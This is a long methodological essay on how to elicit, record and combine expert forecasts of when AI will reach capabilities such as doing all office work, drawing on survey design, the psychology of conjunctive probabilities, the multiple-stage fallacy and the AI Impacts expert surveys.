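If the forecaster is certain of the date in each case, the split is 40% by the end of 2028, 0% in 2029–2032, and 60% in 2033–2040. A weakest-link reading gives 2036. This is the correct median, because the cumulative probability stays at 40% until 2036 and then jumps to 100%. But recording only 2036 omits the 40% chance that the target capability will arrive eight years earlier, which a government or an employer would want to know about.

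No other single year summarizes the forecast much better. If the forecaster raised the probability for present methods slightly, to 51%, the median would jump from 2036 to 2028. The probability-weighted average of the two dates falls between 2032 and 2033, when the forecaster thinks there is no chance of arrival.

The forecaster will usually also be unsure of the date within each case. The table gives invented probabilities that keep the medians at the end of 2028 and the end of 2036.

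| Probability of arrival | To end of 2028 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2040 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If present methods suffice | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| If AI needs a new method | 0% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Mixture with weights of 40% and 60% | 20% | 34% | 28% | 18% |

The overall median is now in mid-2032, so a record of 2036 is more than four years too late. A reader who mistook the second row for the whole forecast would see a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2032, but the forecaster's figure is 54%.

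For alternative cases, the latest of the case medians is never too early as the overall median. By that date, every case has at least a 50% chance of having produced the target capability, so their weighted average is at least 50% too. For joint requirements, the latest date is never too late, so a recorder who writes down "2036" without knowing which kind of list the forecaster meant can't tell whether the correct median would be earlier or later.

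Surveys sometimes ask about only one of the cases. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". To turn an answer into an unconditional forecast, a reader would also need the respondent's probability of such a disruption and the dates they would expect for AI if it happened.

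Many forecasts contain both structures. For example, AI might need all three office abilities whether or not it also needs a new learning method. The recorder should then work out when AI will have all the requirements in each case, and then average the cases. The earlier example of fast and slow AI research followed this order and gave a 32.1% chance of having all three abilities by the end of 2032. Averaging each milestone's probability over the two cases first and then multiplying would give 21.6%, because it ignores that the milestones tend to come early or late together.

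### What a correct split leaves out

A split for the whole target can be accurate without showing which milestone the forecaster expects last. Suppose a second office-work forecaster swaps the first forecaster's probabilities for learning on the job and client work. If both treat the milestones as independent, multiplying the probabilities gives them the same split. But they disagree about what is holding AI back, and a convincing demonstration of live client work should affect the first one's forecast more.

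The split can lose considerable detail. The first forecaster thinks there is a 78.4% chance that AI still cannot do the whole job at the end of 2032. Dividing each milestone's chance of being missing by this figure shows that, in those futures, there is a 77% chance that AI cannot do client work, a 51% chance that it cannot learn on the job and a 13% chance that it cannot do week-long work reliably. Readers could not work out these figures from the split. The percentages add up to more than 100% because AI may lack several abilities at once.

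A split also leaves out the forecaster's reasons. A forecaster might put 28% on "later or never" because they doubt the technology or because they expect governments to forbid it. Müller and Bostrom looked for a link between dates and reasons by first asking respondents which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. They wondered, for instance, whether people who thought AI needed a body would give later dates. They found no relevant correlations, but their list of approaches was eclectic and respondents could tick as many as they liked, so a better question might have found some.

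Grace and colleagues took a more direct approach in their survey of AI researchers. Before asking when machines could take over all occupations, they had respondents write in an existing occupation that would probably be among the last. Splitting probability across date ranges can't replace a question like this, however narrow the ranges are.

### The width of the ranges

Wide ranges make the median hard to locate. The hypothetical forecaster puts about half of the probability in 2033–2040, and the recorded probabilities alone are consistent with a median in any of those eight years. Splitting the range in two would narrow this down. Interpolating the component forecasts gives about 21% for 2033–2036 and 29% for 2037–2040, which places the median in 2037–2040.

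Gaps between the answer options can distort the results more. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about when AI systems would have experiences that feel like something from their own point of view. One question asked for the earliest year in which this was more than 50% likely, and the recorded choices were 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". About 59% of the researchers chose 2024 or 2034. Later in the survey, half of the researchers gave probabilities for named years, and their median probability for 2034 was only 25%. The other half named years for given probabilities, and their median for a 50% chance was 2050, which the earlier question had not offered. Dreksler and colleagues had by then given a fuller definition of subjective experience, which may explain some of the difference, but the lack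 of options between 2034 and 2100 very likely contributed too.

Overlapping ranges also make answers ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom publish some results from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. In one multiple-choice question, attendees voted on when people would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to simulate thought. The options included "within the next 10 years", "within the next 25 years" and "within the next 50 years". Somebody who expected this in eight years could truthfully have picked any of these three.

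Improving the ranges in a repeated survey makes its results hard to compare with earlier ones. In 2014 the organizers of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters narrowed the ranges for one of their inflation questions from one percentage point to half a point. Vansteenberghe found that the average variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely each forecaster spread the probability, fell from 0.740 to 0.346. A standard correction for the width of the ranges accounts for only about 0.06 of this 0.394 drop. The new form also covered a smaller span, with an open top range that began at 4% inflation instead of 8%, and forecasters may have adjusted their answers to fit the form.

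The change could easily have misled researchers about the effect of the numerical inflation target that the Federal Reserve had announced two years earlier, in 2012. A simple comparison of forecasts before and after the announcement suggests that it made forecasters more confident, because the variance of their forecasts became much less sensitive to how far expected inflation was from the target, with the slope falling from 0.291 to 0.072. But 1,446 of the 1,744 later forecasts used the new ranges, and among forecasts with the old ranges the slope rose.

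Repeating a survey of AI timelines creates a further difficulty, because a range that ends on a fixed date gets shorter each time. "To the end of 2028" covers two years for someone who answers at the end of 2026 and one year for someone who answers at the end of 2027. If the surveyor instead uses "the next two years", the calendar dates move. Calendar years are probably safer, since they leave less doubt about what the respondent meant. Grace and colleagues asked for a number of years, and some participants wrote a date such as 2033 instead of 10. The Philadelphia Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, now runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters and is still not certain which years some of the survey's probabilities from early 1985 and 1986 refer to.

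### The open last range

The last range in a date-range split has no end date, so the form doesn't show where in that range the forecaster's probability lies. Vansteenberghe points out that any placement within an open range is the analyst's assumption. For example, the ECB survey had a top range of "5% inflation or more", which Vansteenberghe closed at 10.62%, the highest inflation in the euro area during the period. In most years this choice hardly mattered because forecasters put almost no probability in the top range. In 2022 and 2023 they put so much there that Vansteenberghe treats the measured uncertainty as only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

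The assumed end of the last range can change the average arrival date by several years. Suppose none of the hypothetical forecaster's 28% in the last range means "never", and an analyst places the probability in each range at its midpoint. If the analyst closes the last range at the end of 2060, the average arrival date is in 2039. If the analyst closes it at the end of 2100, the average moves to early 2045. The median stays in mid-2037 either way, because the cumulative probability passes 50% before the last range begins. This stability is a good reason to report medians, but it holds only if less than half of the probability is in the last range.

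In a poll at the AI@50 conference, far too many answers fell in the last range. Voters were asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years", another 50 chose "never", and only 23 chose one of the three ranges covering the first fifty years. Voters picked a single range rather than giving probabilities, but the poll had the same fault, because most of its ranges covered a period in which few voters expected machines to reach the milestone.

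Economists redraw their ranges when this happens. *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023) describes how the ECB shifted its ranges after the global financial crisis and again after COVID-19, so that forecasters could give more detail about outcomes that had previously been extreme. In the second quarter of 2020, the organizers of the US survey raised the start of the top range for economic growth from 6% to 16% and lowered the upper limit of the bottom range from −3% to −12%.

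Redrawing the ranges helps only in later rounds, so analysts have to repair the forecasts from earlier ones. Manzan, in *Are Professional Forecasters Bayesian?*, reconstructs forecasts in which a large probability falls in an open range. Usually the forecaster has also given some probability to the closed ranges next to it, and an analyst can use those probabilities as a guide to the shape of the rest. The analyst has no such guide when all the probability is in the open range.

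In AI forecasts, probability now crowds into the first range instead of the last. On the form used for the hypothetical forecaster, Lifland and colleagues would put roughly half or more of their probability for AI that beats top human experts into the first range, so a reader could not tell whether they expected it in early 2027 or late 2028. To record views like theirs, a survey needs ranges of a few months for the next two years, as well as much longer ranges for people who expect slower progress.

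### Room for "never"

"Later or never" combines two beliefs that call for different plans. The hypothetical forecaster who gives it 28% might believe that AI will almost certainly do all office work by 2050, or that it probably never will if it hasn't by 2040. Recording one more probability would show which the forecaster believes.

A form without "never" can also distort the rest of the answer. In one version of the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, respondents had to name the years in which AI subjective experience would become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and could not answer "never". When asked separately, the researchers surveyed gave a median probability of 10% and an average of almost 29% that it would never happen. Anyone whose probability of "never" was above 10% could not truthfully give a year for 90%. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the missing option may have made the dates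 earlier and less reliable.

Even when a form includes "never", analysts can leave it out of their analysis. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 7 for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom excluded these answers from their averages, and their median year for a 90% chance was 2075. If the other 142 respondents all gave a year, about 71 of them answered 2075 or earlier, which is only about 42% of all respondents. Counting "never" as later than any year would have moved the median later without requiring an invented year.

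The AI@50 votes suggest that a "never" option matters most for targets with many requirements. For simulating every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of voters chose "never", compared with 21% for understanding the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought and 14% for understanding its architecture well enough to do so. Neither kind of understanding is strictly a component milestone, since somebody might build such a machine without it, and different numbers of people voted on each question. Still, the pattern is consistent with each extra requirement adding another way to fail.

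### The shape inside a range

To find a median or an average from a forecast split into ranges, an analyst must assume how the probability is distributed inside each range. The simplest assumption is that all of it falls at the midpoint. Another is that it is spread evenly, which is the same as drawing a straight line between the cumulative probabilities at the ends of the range. Vansteenberghe uses midpoints for averages and variances but straight lines for medians. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) takes the average from midpoints, adds the variance that an even spread would produce within each range, and then replaces the whole forecast with a normal distribution.

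These choices make only a small difference for the hypothetical forecaster. Drawing a straight line across 2033–2040 puts the median about half a year earlier than interpolating each milestone separately, because the forecaster's probability is concentrated towards the end of the range. Narrower ranges reduce this error because they limit how far a straight line can misplace the median.

A smooth curve fitted to the entire forecast can be much further off, especially for alternative cases. The gamma distributions that Grace and colleagues used have only two adjustable numbers, so they usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. They also have only one peak. The forecast of someone who expects 2028 with present methods and 2036 with a new one has two peaks, and that person would give 2028 as the year for a 10% chance and 2036 for both 50% and 90%. A gamma curve would assign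 probability to the years in between, when the forecaster is sure that nothing will happen. Dreksler and colleagues tried to avoid the poor fit by searching for a distribution that accurately matched each respondent's answers. But many curves can pass through the same three points, and the respondent has not chosen among them.

The forecaster's original probabilities are worth publishing next to any curve. A surveyor can also prevent some errors while the forecaster is filling in the form. For a question about the effects of AI, Müller and Bostrom displayed the running total of each respondent's probabilities, in green when it was 100% and in red otherwise. The same display would work for date ranges.

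### Choosing a record

A recorder has to know how the forecaster's dates are related before choosing a format. If all the dates could come true in the same future, and the target capability can't arrive until every one has passed, they are joint requirements or steps in a chain. If one date coming true would make the others irrelevant, they are alternatives.

| What the forecaster believes | Record that fits | Error from using another record |
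|---|---|---|
| AI needs every milestone, and one will clearly come last | The slowest milestone's date, or its probability for each range | A mixture is too early, because it counts milestones that are not enough by themselves |
| AI needs every milestone, and several may come last | A date-range split for the whole target | The slowest milestone's date is usually too early, and a mixture's median is no later |
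| Only one of several cases will hold | A mixture, weighted by the forecaster's probability for each case | The latest date is usually too late, and hides the chance of an early arrival |
| Each step can begin only when the one before is complete | A date-range split for the end of the last step, including all the waiting | The latest date is too early if the forecaster dated each step as if it could begin now; a mixture counts one finished step as the whole chain |

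## How people judge several requirements at once

To give a date-range split for a whole target capability, a forecaster has to combine several uncertain milestones in their head. A surveyor can instead ask about each milestone and calculate the combined forecast, but the result is only as good as the forecaster's figures for the milestones. Psychologists have tested both kinds of judgement since at least the 1970s, mostly with marbles, bets, errands and events less than two years away, so their experiments are better evidence for the direction of errors in long-range AI forecasts than for the size of those errors.

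### Direct judgements of the whole

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of events. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes the bets. One paid out for drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out for drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. A significant majority preferred the seven draws, although their chance of success is 0.9⁷, or 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw.

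Tversky and Kahneman explain this by anchoring: people start from the 90% chance of a single draw and adjust it too little. The same habit makes people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. Most participants preferred the 50% bet to a 52% chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red.

A forecaster who anchors in this way will give a date that is too early for a target with many requirements and too late for one that AI could reach by any of several routes. Tversky and Kahneman similarly argued that people are too confident that a new product will be finished on time because they overestimate the chance that every step will succeed.

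Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured how much people overestimate the chance of two results occurring together. They showed 29 students in Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course, 40 draws from each of five boxes of solid and striped marbles. They then asked for the chance of a given result from one box or from two boxes at once. The estimates were on average 3 percentage points too high for single boxes and 18 points too high for pairs. After another 40 draws from each box, the students ranked the pairs more accurately but still overestimated their chances by 17 points. About half the time, they rated a pair of results as more likely than one of the two results alone, although a pair can't be more likely than either of its results.

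Most students whose answers were consistent seemed to be averaging the two probabilities instead of multiplying them. A rule that gives the lower probability a weight of 80% and the higher one 20% predicted the answers of 14 out of 19 of them better than multiplication did. If the hypothetical office-work forecaster applied this rule to learning on the job (60% by the end of 2032) and live client work (40%), they would give 44% for having both by then, when the correct figure for independent milestones is 24%. With linear interpolation between the dates, the median date for the pair would be spring 2034 instead of spring 2037. That is earlier than the end of 2034, the date from the weakest-link reading, so asking about the whole target is not always better than recording the slowest milestone.

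Professional forecasters make the same kind of mistake. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it. A detailed AI scenario in which each advance leads naturally to the next could well have the same effect.

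People overrate the probability of combinations in many settings, but not all. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, found this error for repeated and one-off events, with and without a causal link between them. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, found that people often estimate the probability of two events both happening by averaging their separate probabilities. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known test with 1,032 participants, using descriptions of two invented people. Participants again overrated a combination of traits for "Linda", an outspoken former student activist, but not for "James".

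### Judging the parts and calculating the whole

In their second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues gave 41 students four boxes and asked them to estimate each box before judging pairs. About half could see their single-box estimates while they judged the pairs. Those students overestimated the pairs by 8 points on average, compared with 20 points for the students who had to rely on memory.

Seeing the numbers helped some students much more than others. In the last of three rounds, eight of the 20 rated a pair as more likely than one of its parts in less than 10% of their answers, but six did so in more than 90%. The students' single-box estimates were on average only 1 to 3 points too high, so most of the remaining error came from combining them. Nilsson and colleagues could probably have removed most of that error by multiplying the estimates for the students. A surveyor can do the same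 for AI milestones, but must also find out how the milestones are related, because they may not be independent, as the marbles were by design.

Multiplying the estimated chances of several requirements carries over any errors in those estimates. In the first experiment, two of the boxes contained 95% solid marbles, but the students' average estimates were 83% and 82%. The true chance of drawing a solid marble from both is 90%, while the two averages multiply to 68%. With seven such requirements, each estimated at 83%, the calculated chance would be 27% instead of 70%. The students' average estimates for drawing a striped marble from those boxes were 24% and 27%, when the true chance was 5%. A forecaster whose estimates are too close to 50% in this way will get too late a date if most of the requirements are nearly certain, and too early a date if most are very unlikely.

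Splitting a target into more parts increases the effect of a consistent bias. If a forecaster underestimates the probability of each of ten requirements by a tenth, say 81% instead of 90%, the product of those probabilities is 65% too low. If the errors are unrelated and as likely to be high as low, many of them cancel, and the typical error in the product is only about half as large. Splitting a target therefore works best with a few parts that the forecaster knows something about.

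### Listing what a task involves

Even a surveyor who only wants a figure for the whole has to decide how much detail to put in the question. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that a description A brings to mind, and s(B) is the same for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

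s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Listing the parts of A, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to raise s(A). People give "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" a higher probability than "death from an accident". Listing the parts of B lowers the judged probability of A. To check that people weren't taking the wording as a hint, Tversky and Koehler asked each participant what percentage of couples had a number of children equal to the last digit of the participant's phone number. The estimates for the digits still added up to more than 100%.

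The formula also implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals above and below 100%, so the theory is not exactly right even in this simple case.

The direction of the effect in an AI forecast depends on what the surveyor lists. Listing technical routes to the target capability should make an early date seem more likely, while listing joint requirements should push the date later because it reminds the forecaster of ways to fail.

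In 2004, Kruger and Evans tested how unpacking a task, or dividing it into steps, affects people's estimates of how long it will take. One of their scenarios was getting ready for a date. According to Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, people gave longer estimates when the task was unpacked and underestimated the actual time by less. This effect may help explain why AI researchers give later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks.

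Later studies have been less encouraging. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, randomly assigned workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, to one of two surveys and found that unpacking a to-do list did not significantly reduce their underestimates. Carney (2023) reports in a conference poster that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was a matter of chance, such as traffic on the way to the airport. Much of the uncertainty about AI milestones comes from not knowing how hard the remaining problems are, so unpacking might change forecasts very little. These experiments are also more relevant to milestones in sequence than to those researchers can pursue in parallel, because the steps of an errand usually follow one another.

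### Dividing up the calendar

In a date-range split, the surveyor has to divide time into separate periods. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for all the events listed. They suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The answers therefore depend on how the analyst has divided up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

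Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that the wording of a question can affect the probabilities people give. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day next week?" suggests two possibilities and a starting point of one half, while "Which day will be the hottest?" suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of one seventh. People's probabilities for Sunday leaned towards the starting point suggested by the question.

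Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 American participants. The reviewing service Peer Community In puts the replication's statistical power, its chance of detecting the effects being tested, above 95%. Ding and Feldman found overall support for partition dependence, but it varied more with context than they had expected.

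A simple model shows what this could do to a date-range split. Suppose the form has n ranges, and the forecaster gives a weight w to equal shares:

recorded probability = (1 − w) × true belief + w × 1/n.

The table applies this to the hypothetical forecaster's beliefs about the whole target, assuming independent milestones and an invented weight of 30%. Both forms have eight ranges. The first has one for each year from 2027 to 2032, one for 2033–2040 and one for everything else. The second has one for all dates up to the end of 2032, one for 2033–2040 and six for later dates and "never".

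| | By end of 2032 | 2033–2040 | Later or never | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 21.6% | 50.4% | 28% | mid-2037 |
| Form with many early ranges | 37.6% | 39.0% | 23.4% | mid-2035 |
| Form with many late ranges | 18.9% | 39.0% | 42.1% | spring 2039 |

The same beliefs produce medians almost four years apart. This complicates surveys that use narrow early ranges to record fast forecasts, because those ranges will also lead people who expect slow progress to put probability on early dates.

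Expertise may reduce the pull towards equal shares. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, also found this pull when people divided money among beneficiaries or spread enjoyable experiences over future periods, but it was weaker among people with more relevant experience. AI researchers know their field, though few have much practice at predicting the dates of milestones decades ahead. Letting people answer with a lower and an upper probability does not remove the effect, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*.

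A fixed-years question avoids the long list of ranges, but its two possible outcomes, that the milestone arrives by the named year or that it doesn't, pull answers towards 50%. Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper reports a test with 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values that they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of being too high. A second group saw the medians of those values and gave odds that the true figure was on one side of each. The second group's median odds were 3 to 1, while the first group's answers implied 9 to 1. If the same holds for dates, a forecaster who would name a certain year for a 10% chance might give that year 25% on a fixed-years form.

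People make the opposite error when they name values for given probabilities, setting ranges that are too narrow. In most studies of this format, about 30% of the true values fell outside the ranges that people were 98% sure of. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a suitable combination of the two methods might cancel the errors.

Another remedy is to ask for several cumulative probabilities separately and subtract them. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* explores this kind of approach, using a model in which people mix their evidence with a prior belief that all possible answers are equally likely. If each question has two possible answers and the prior has weight w, the prior adds w/2 to every cumulative probability, and this amount cancels when one is subtracted from another. The differences are all too small by the same factor, but their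 proportions are correct.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The experiments with marbles suggest that forecasters should judge each requirement separately and use a calculator to multiply the probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues that this method misleads forecasters, and he calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

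Yudkowsky describes three mistakes people make when they estimate an outcome's probability by breaking it into stages. They judge each stage by their present beliefs instead of imagining a world in which the earlier stages have succeeded. They list stages that the outcome doesn't require. They also avoid probabilities close to 100%, so a long enough list makes any outcome look unlikely. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes him calling this "a doomed methodology".

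The mistake about earlier stages matters a great deal for AI milestones, because they have causes in common. In the office-work forecast with a fast and a slow case for AI research, client work has a 40% chance by the end of 2032. But if AI has by then managed both week-long work and learning on the job, research has probably gone fast: the chance of the fast case rises from 50% to 78%, and the chance of client work to 57%. The correct calculation is

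0.90 × 0.63 × 0.57 = 0.32,

where each figure assumes success at the earlier milestones. Ignoring the shared cause gives 21.6%, and therefore too late a date.

Yudkowsky also singled out an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that every probability in the estimate already assumed that the earlier steps had gone well, and that he knew of no plausible alternative route. He conceded that it is hard to imagine a surprising success vividly enough. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example of such a success. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If both went well, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the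 later problems less likely.

Kaufman defended the general method with the example of a conversion funnel, the series of steps that turns a visitor into a customer. He wrote that people who estimate each step and multiply do much better than those who guess the overall rate. Another commenter, discussing Kaufman's reply, recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. This evidence is anecdotal, and a business can measure its funnel in a way that isn't possible for the path to a new kind of AI. But Yudkowsky's case also rests on very few examples, and traders in the 2016 prediction markets had learned things about the race that had nothing to do with conditioning.

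Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, applied the method to AI. Among other steps, they gave a 60% chance to good enough algorithms, 40% to fast enough training and 16% to low enough running costs. Multiplying these three gives 3.8%, and multiplying the full list gives 0.4%. A critic objected that exceptional progress in one area could make up for a shortfall in another, as when better algorithms reduce the need for cheap hardware. Requiring success in every area separately is like estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. That would give about 3%, when the right answer is 50%.

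Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that each of their probabilities assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that some would have been far lower otherwise. The critic also acknowledged that the pair had considered much more efficient algorithms when estimating running costs. They had therefore avoided the crudest forms of the fallacy, but their result still looks much too low beside the 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues give for AI beating top human experts before 2028. The two forecasts define their targets differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

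Multiplying the probabilities of several stages can still give a high result. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares went through the steps of an argument for catastrophe and reached 77%, compared with Joe Carlsmith's 5%. Soares thought even 77% was a bit too low, partly because he had probably not allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because catastrophe could happen in ways the steps didn't cover.

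The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that someone who wants an event to seem likely can list many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give about a 65% chance that at least one works. A forecaster who slightly overestimates each route's chance, or counts the same route twice under different names, will expect the target capability too early.

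Surveyors can prevent some of these errors by asking conditional questions. After recording 90% for week-long work, they can ask how likely learning on the job is by the same date if AI has already managed week-long work, and then how likely live client work is if AI has managed both. They can also ask for a direct estimate of all three together and show the forecaster any difference between it and the product of the three answers, although whichever comes first may anchor the other. If the direct estimate is well above the product, surveyors have to ask the forecaster why, because the forecaster may have averaged the parts or may know of a common cause or an alternative route that the conditional answers left out.

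## What happened when researchers were asked about all tasks and all occupations

The psychologists' marbles and errands involved only a few requirements at a time. AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers when AI will meet targets with thousands of requirements, by putting "every" or "all" in the question. Its surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 are the largest test of such questions. Almost all the questions stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the three sets of answers are easy to compare. The dates are now out of date because respondents gave them before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, but they still show how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question.

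One version of the question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to both versions were told to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, as in serving on a jury, and to think about what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

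Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one version or the other. In 2023 they analyzed 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. These groups are too large for chance differences between the people in them to explain a big difference between the forecasts. Skipped questions can't explain it either. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered the question skipped most often, which was about automating the job of AI researcher. Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, but any bias from this should affect both groups alike.

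The table gives the year by which each group's combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If anything, the order should be the reverse. An occupation is either a large task or a bundle of smaller ones, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. HLMI therefore has all of FAOL's component milestones and possibly some more, such as tasks that nobody does for a living. Adding requirements can only make the latest date later, so

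T_FAOL ≤ T_HLMI.

The FAOL definition is also slightly easier to meet because it requires only that suitable machines "could be built". Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what explains it.

The gap is much smaller at the early end of the forecasts. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. Measured from the date of the survey, though, the FAOL group's waits were about three and a half times as long for a 10% chance (14 years against 4) and nearly four times as long for a 50% chance (93 against 24). The FAOL group seems to have stretched the whole timescale rather than added a fixed delay for a few hard-to-automate jobs.

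The FAOL forecasts were also less stable than those for HLMI. The 50% year for FAOL moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in little more than a year. The 50% year for HLMI moved one year earlier, then another 13 years earlier. A change in how the researchers coded "never" cannot explain the 48-year shift, because it would tend to make the 2023 forecast later. In 2022 they replaced "never" with the latest year anyone else had given, and in 2023 they replaced it with 100,000,000 years.

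People who cite the surveys often give only the HLMI date. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, warn that different framings of a question produce substantially different results, but give only the HLMI date, 2047, for the 2023 survey. AI Impacts published its 2022 HLMI forecast before analyzing the FAOL answers, and warned that the figure would probably be lower than an overall estimate from the survey. Pooling the 2023 answers to the two questions gives a 50% year of 2073, but no respondent was asked for that combined forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that any combined curve depends on how the analyst fits and averages the individual responses.

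### The question about the last occupation

Respondents in the FAOL group first said when four particular occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and said when that would happen. Finally, they gave a date for FAOL itself, which covers all occupations.

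The fifth step comes close to asking for the slowest milestone before asking about all of them together. Someone who has just estimated when, say, psychotherapy will be automated can use that date as a starting point for "all occupations". The HLMI group, which was asked about "every task", had no similar step, so respondents had to think of the hardest task unprompted, if they did so at all.

Because the same person dated the last occupation and FAOL, the two answers are a direct test of how people get from a slowest part to a whole. Suppose a respondent on a fixed-probabilities form gives 60 years for a 50% chance that machines can do the last occupation. There are three possible kinds of answer for FAOL:

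- **Less than 60 years.** This is incoherent. FAOL includes the chosen occupation, so it cannot have a 50% chance any sooner.
- **Exactly 60 years.** The respondent has made a weakest-link reading of their own forecast. That is correct if they are sure the chosen occupation will come last, and too early if several others might.
- **More than 60 years.** The respondent may have allowed for other occupations that could turn out to be harder. They may also have felt that a bigger question needed a bigger number.

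The same test applies to the probabilities on a fixed-years form, where the probability for FAOL should never be higher than the probability for the last occupation.

The main text of the 2023 survey's paper does not include a count of these three kinds of answer. It reports forecasts for the four named occupations and for FAOL, but not for the occupations respondents chose themselves. Grace and colleagues have made the anonymized answers public, so anyone can do the comparison without running another survey. If a large share of the answers were "exactly the same", that would be the best available evidence that AI researchers use the weakest-link rule without being told to.

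Even that count would need some care, because the question asked for an occupation "among the final ones", not the very last, so a respondent could consistently date FAOL a few years later without doing any combining. The number of years respondents added would be more informative than whether they dated FAOL later. If most added only a few years, the late FAOL date would have to come mainly from the date they gave that occupation, whereas if they added fifty, it would come from going from that occupation to all occupations.

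### Milestones dated later than "every task"

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 individual tasks. HLMI requires machines that can do every task, so none of these should be forecast later than HLMI, and most were not. Respondents gave all but six at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports the forecasts for two of the hardest tasks. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar reward), within 27 years. The combined forecast for HLMI was 24 years, three years earlier than the forecast for solving a long-standing problem, even though HLMI covers every task.

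The forecasts in that case could still be consistent. HLMI only requires machines to be better than human workers, who perhaps can't solve the remaining Millennium problems either. A machine could then outperform every mathematician without solving any of these problems. The difference is also small, and each task received only about 250 answers.

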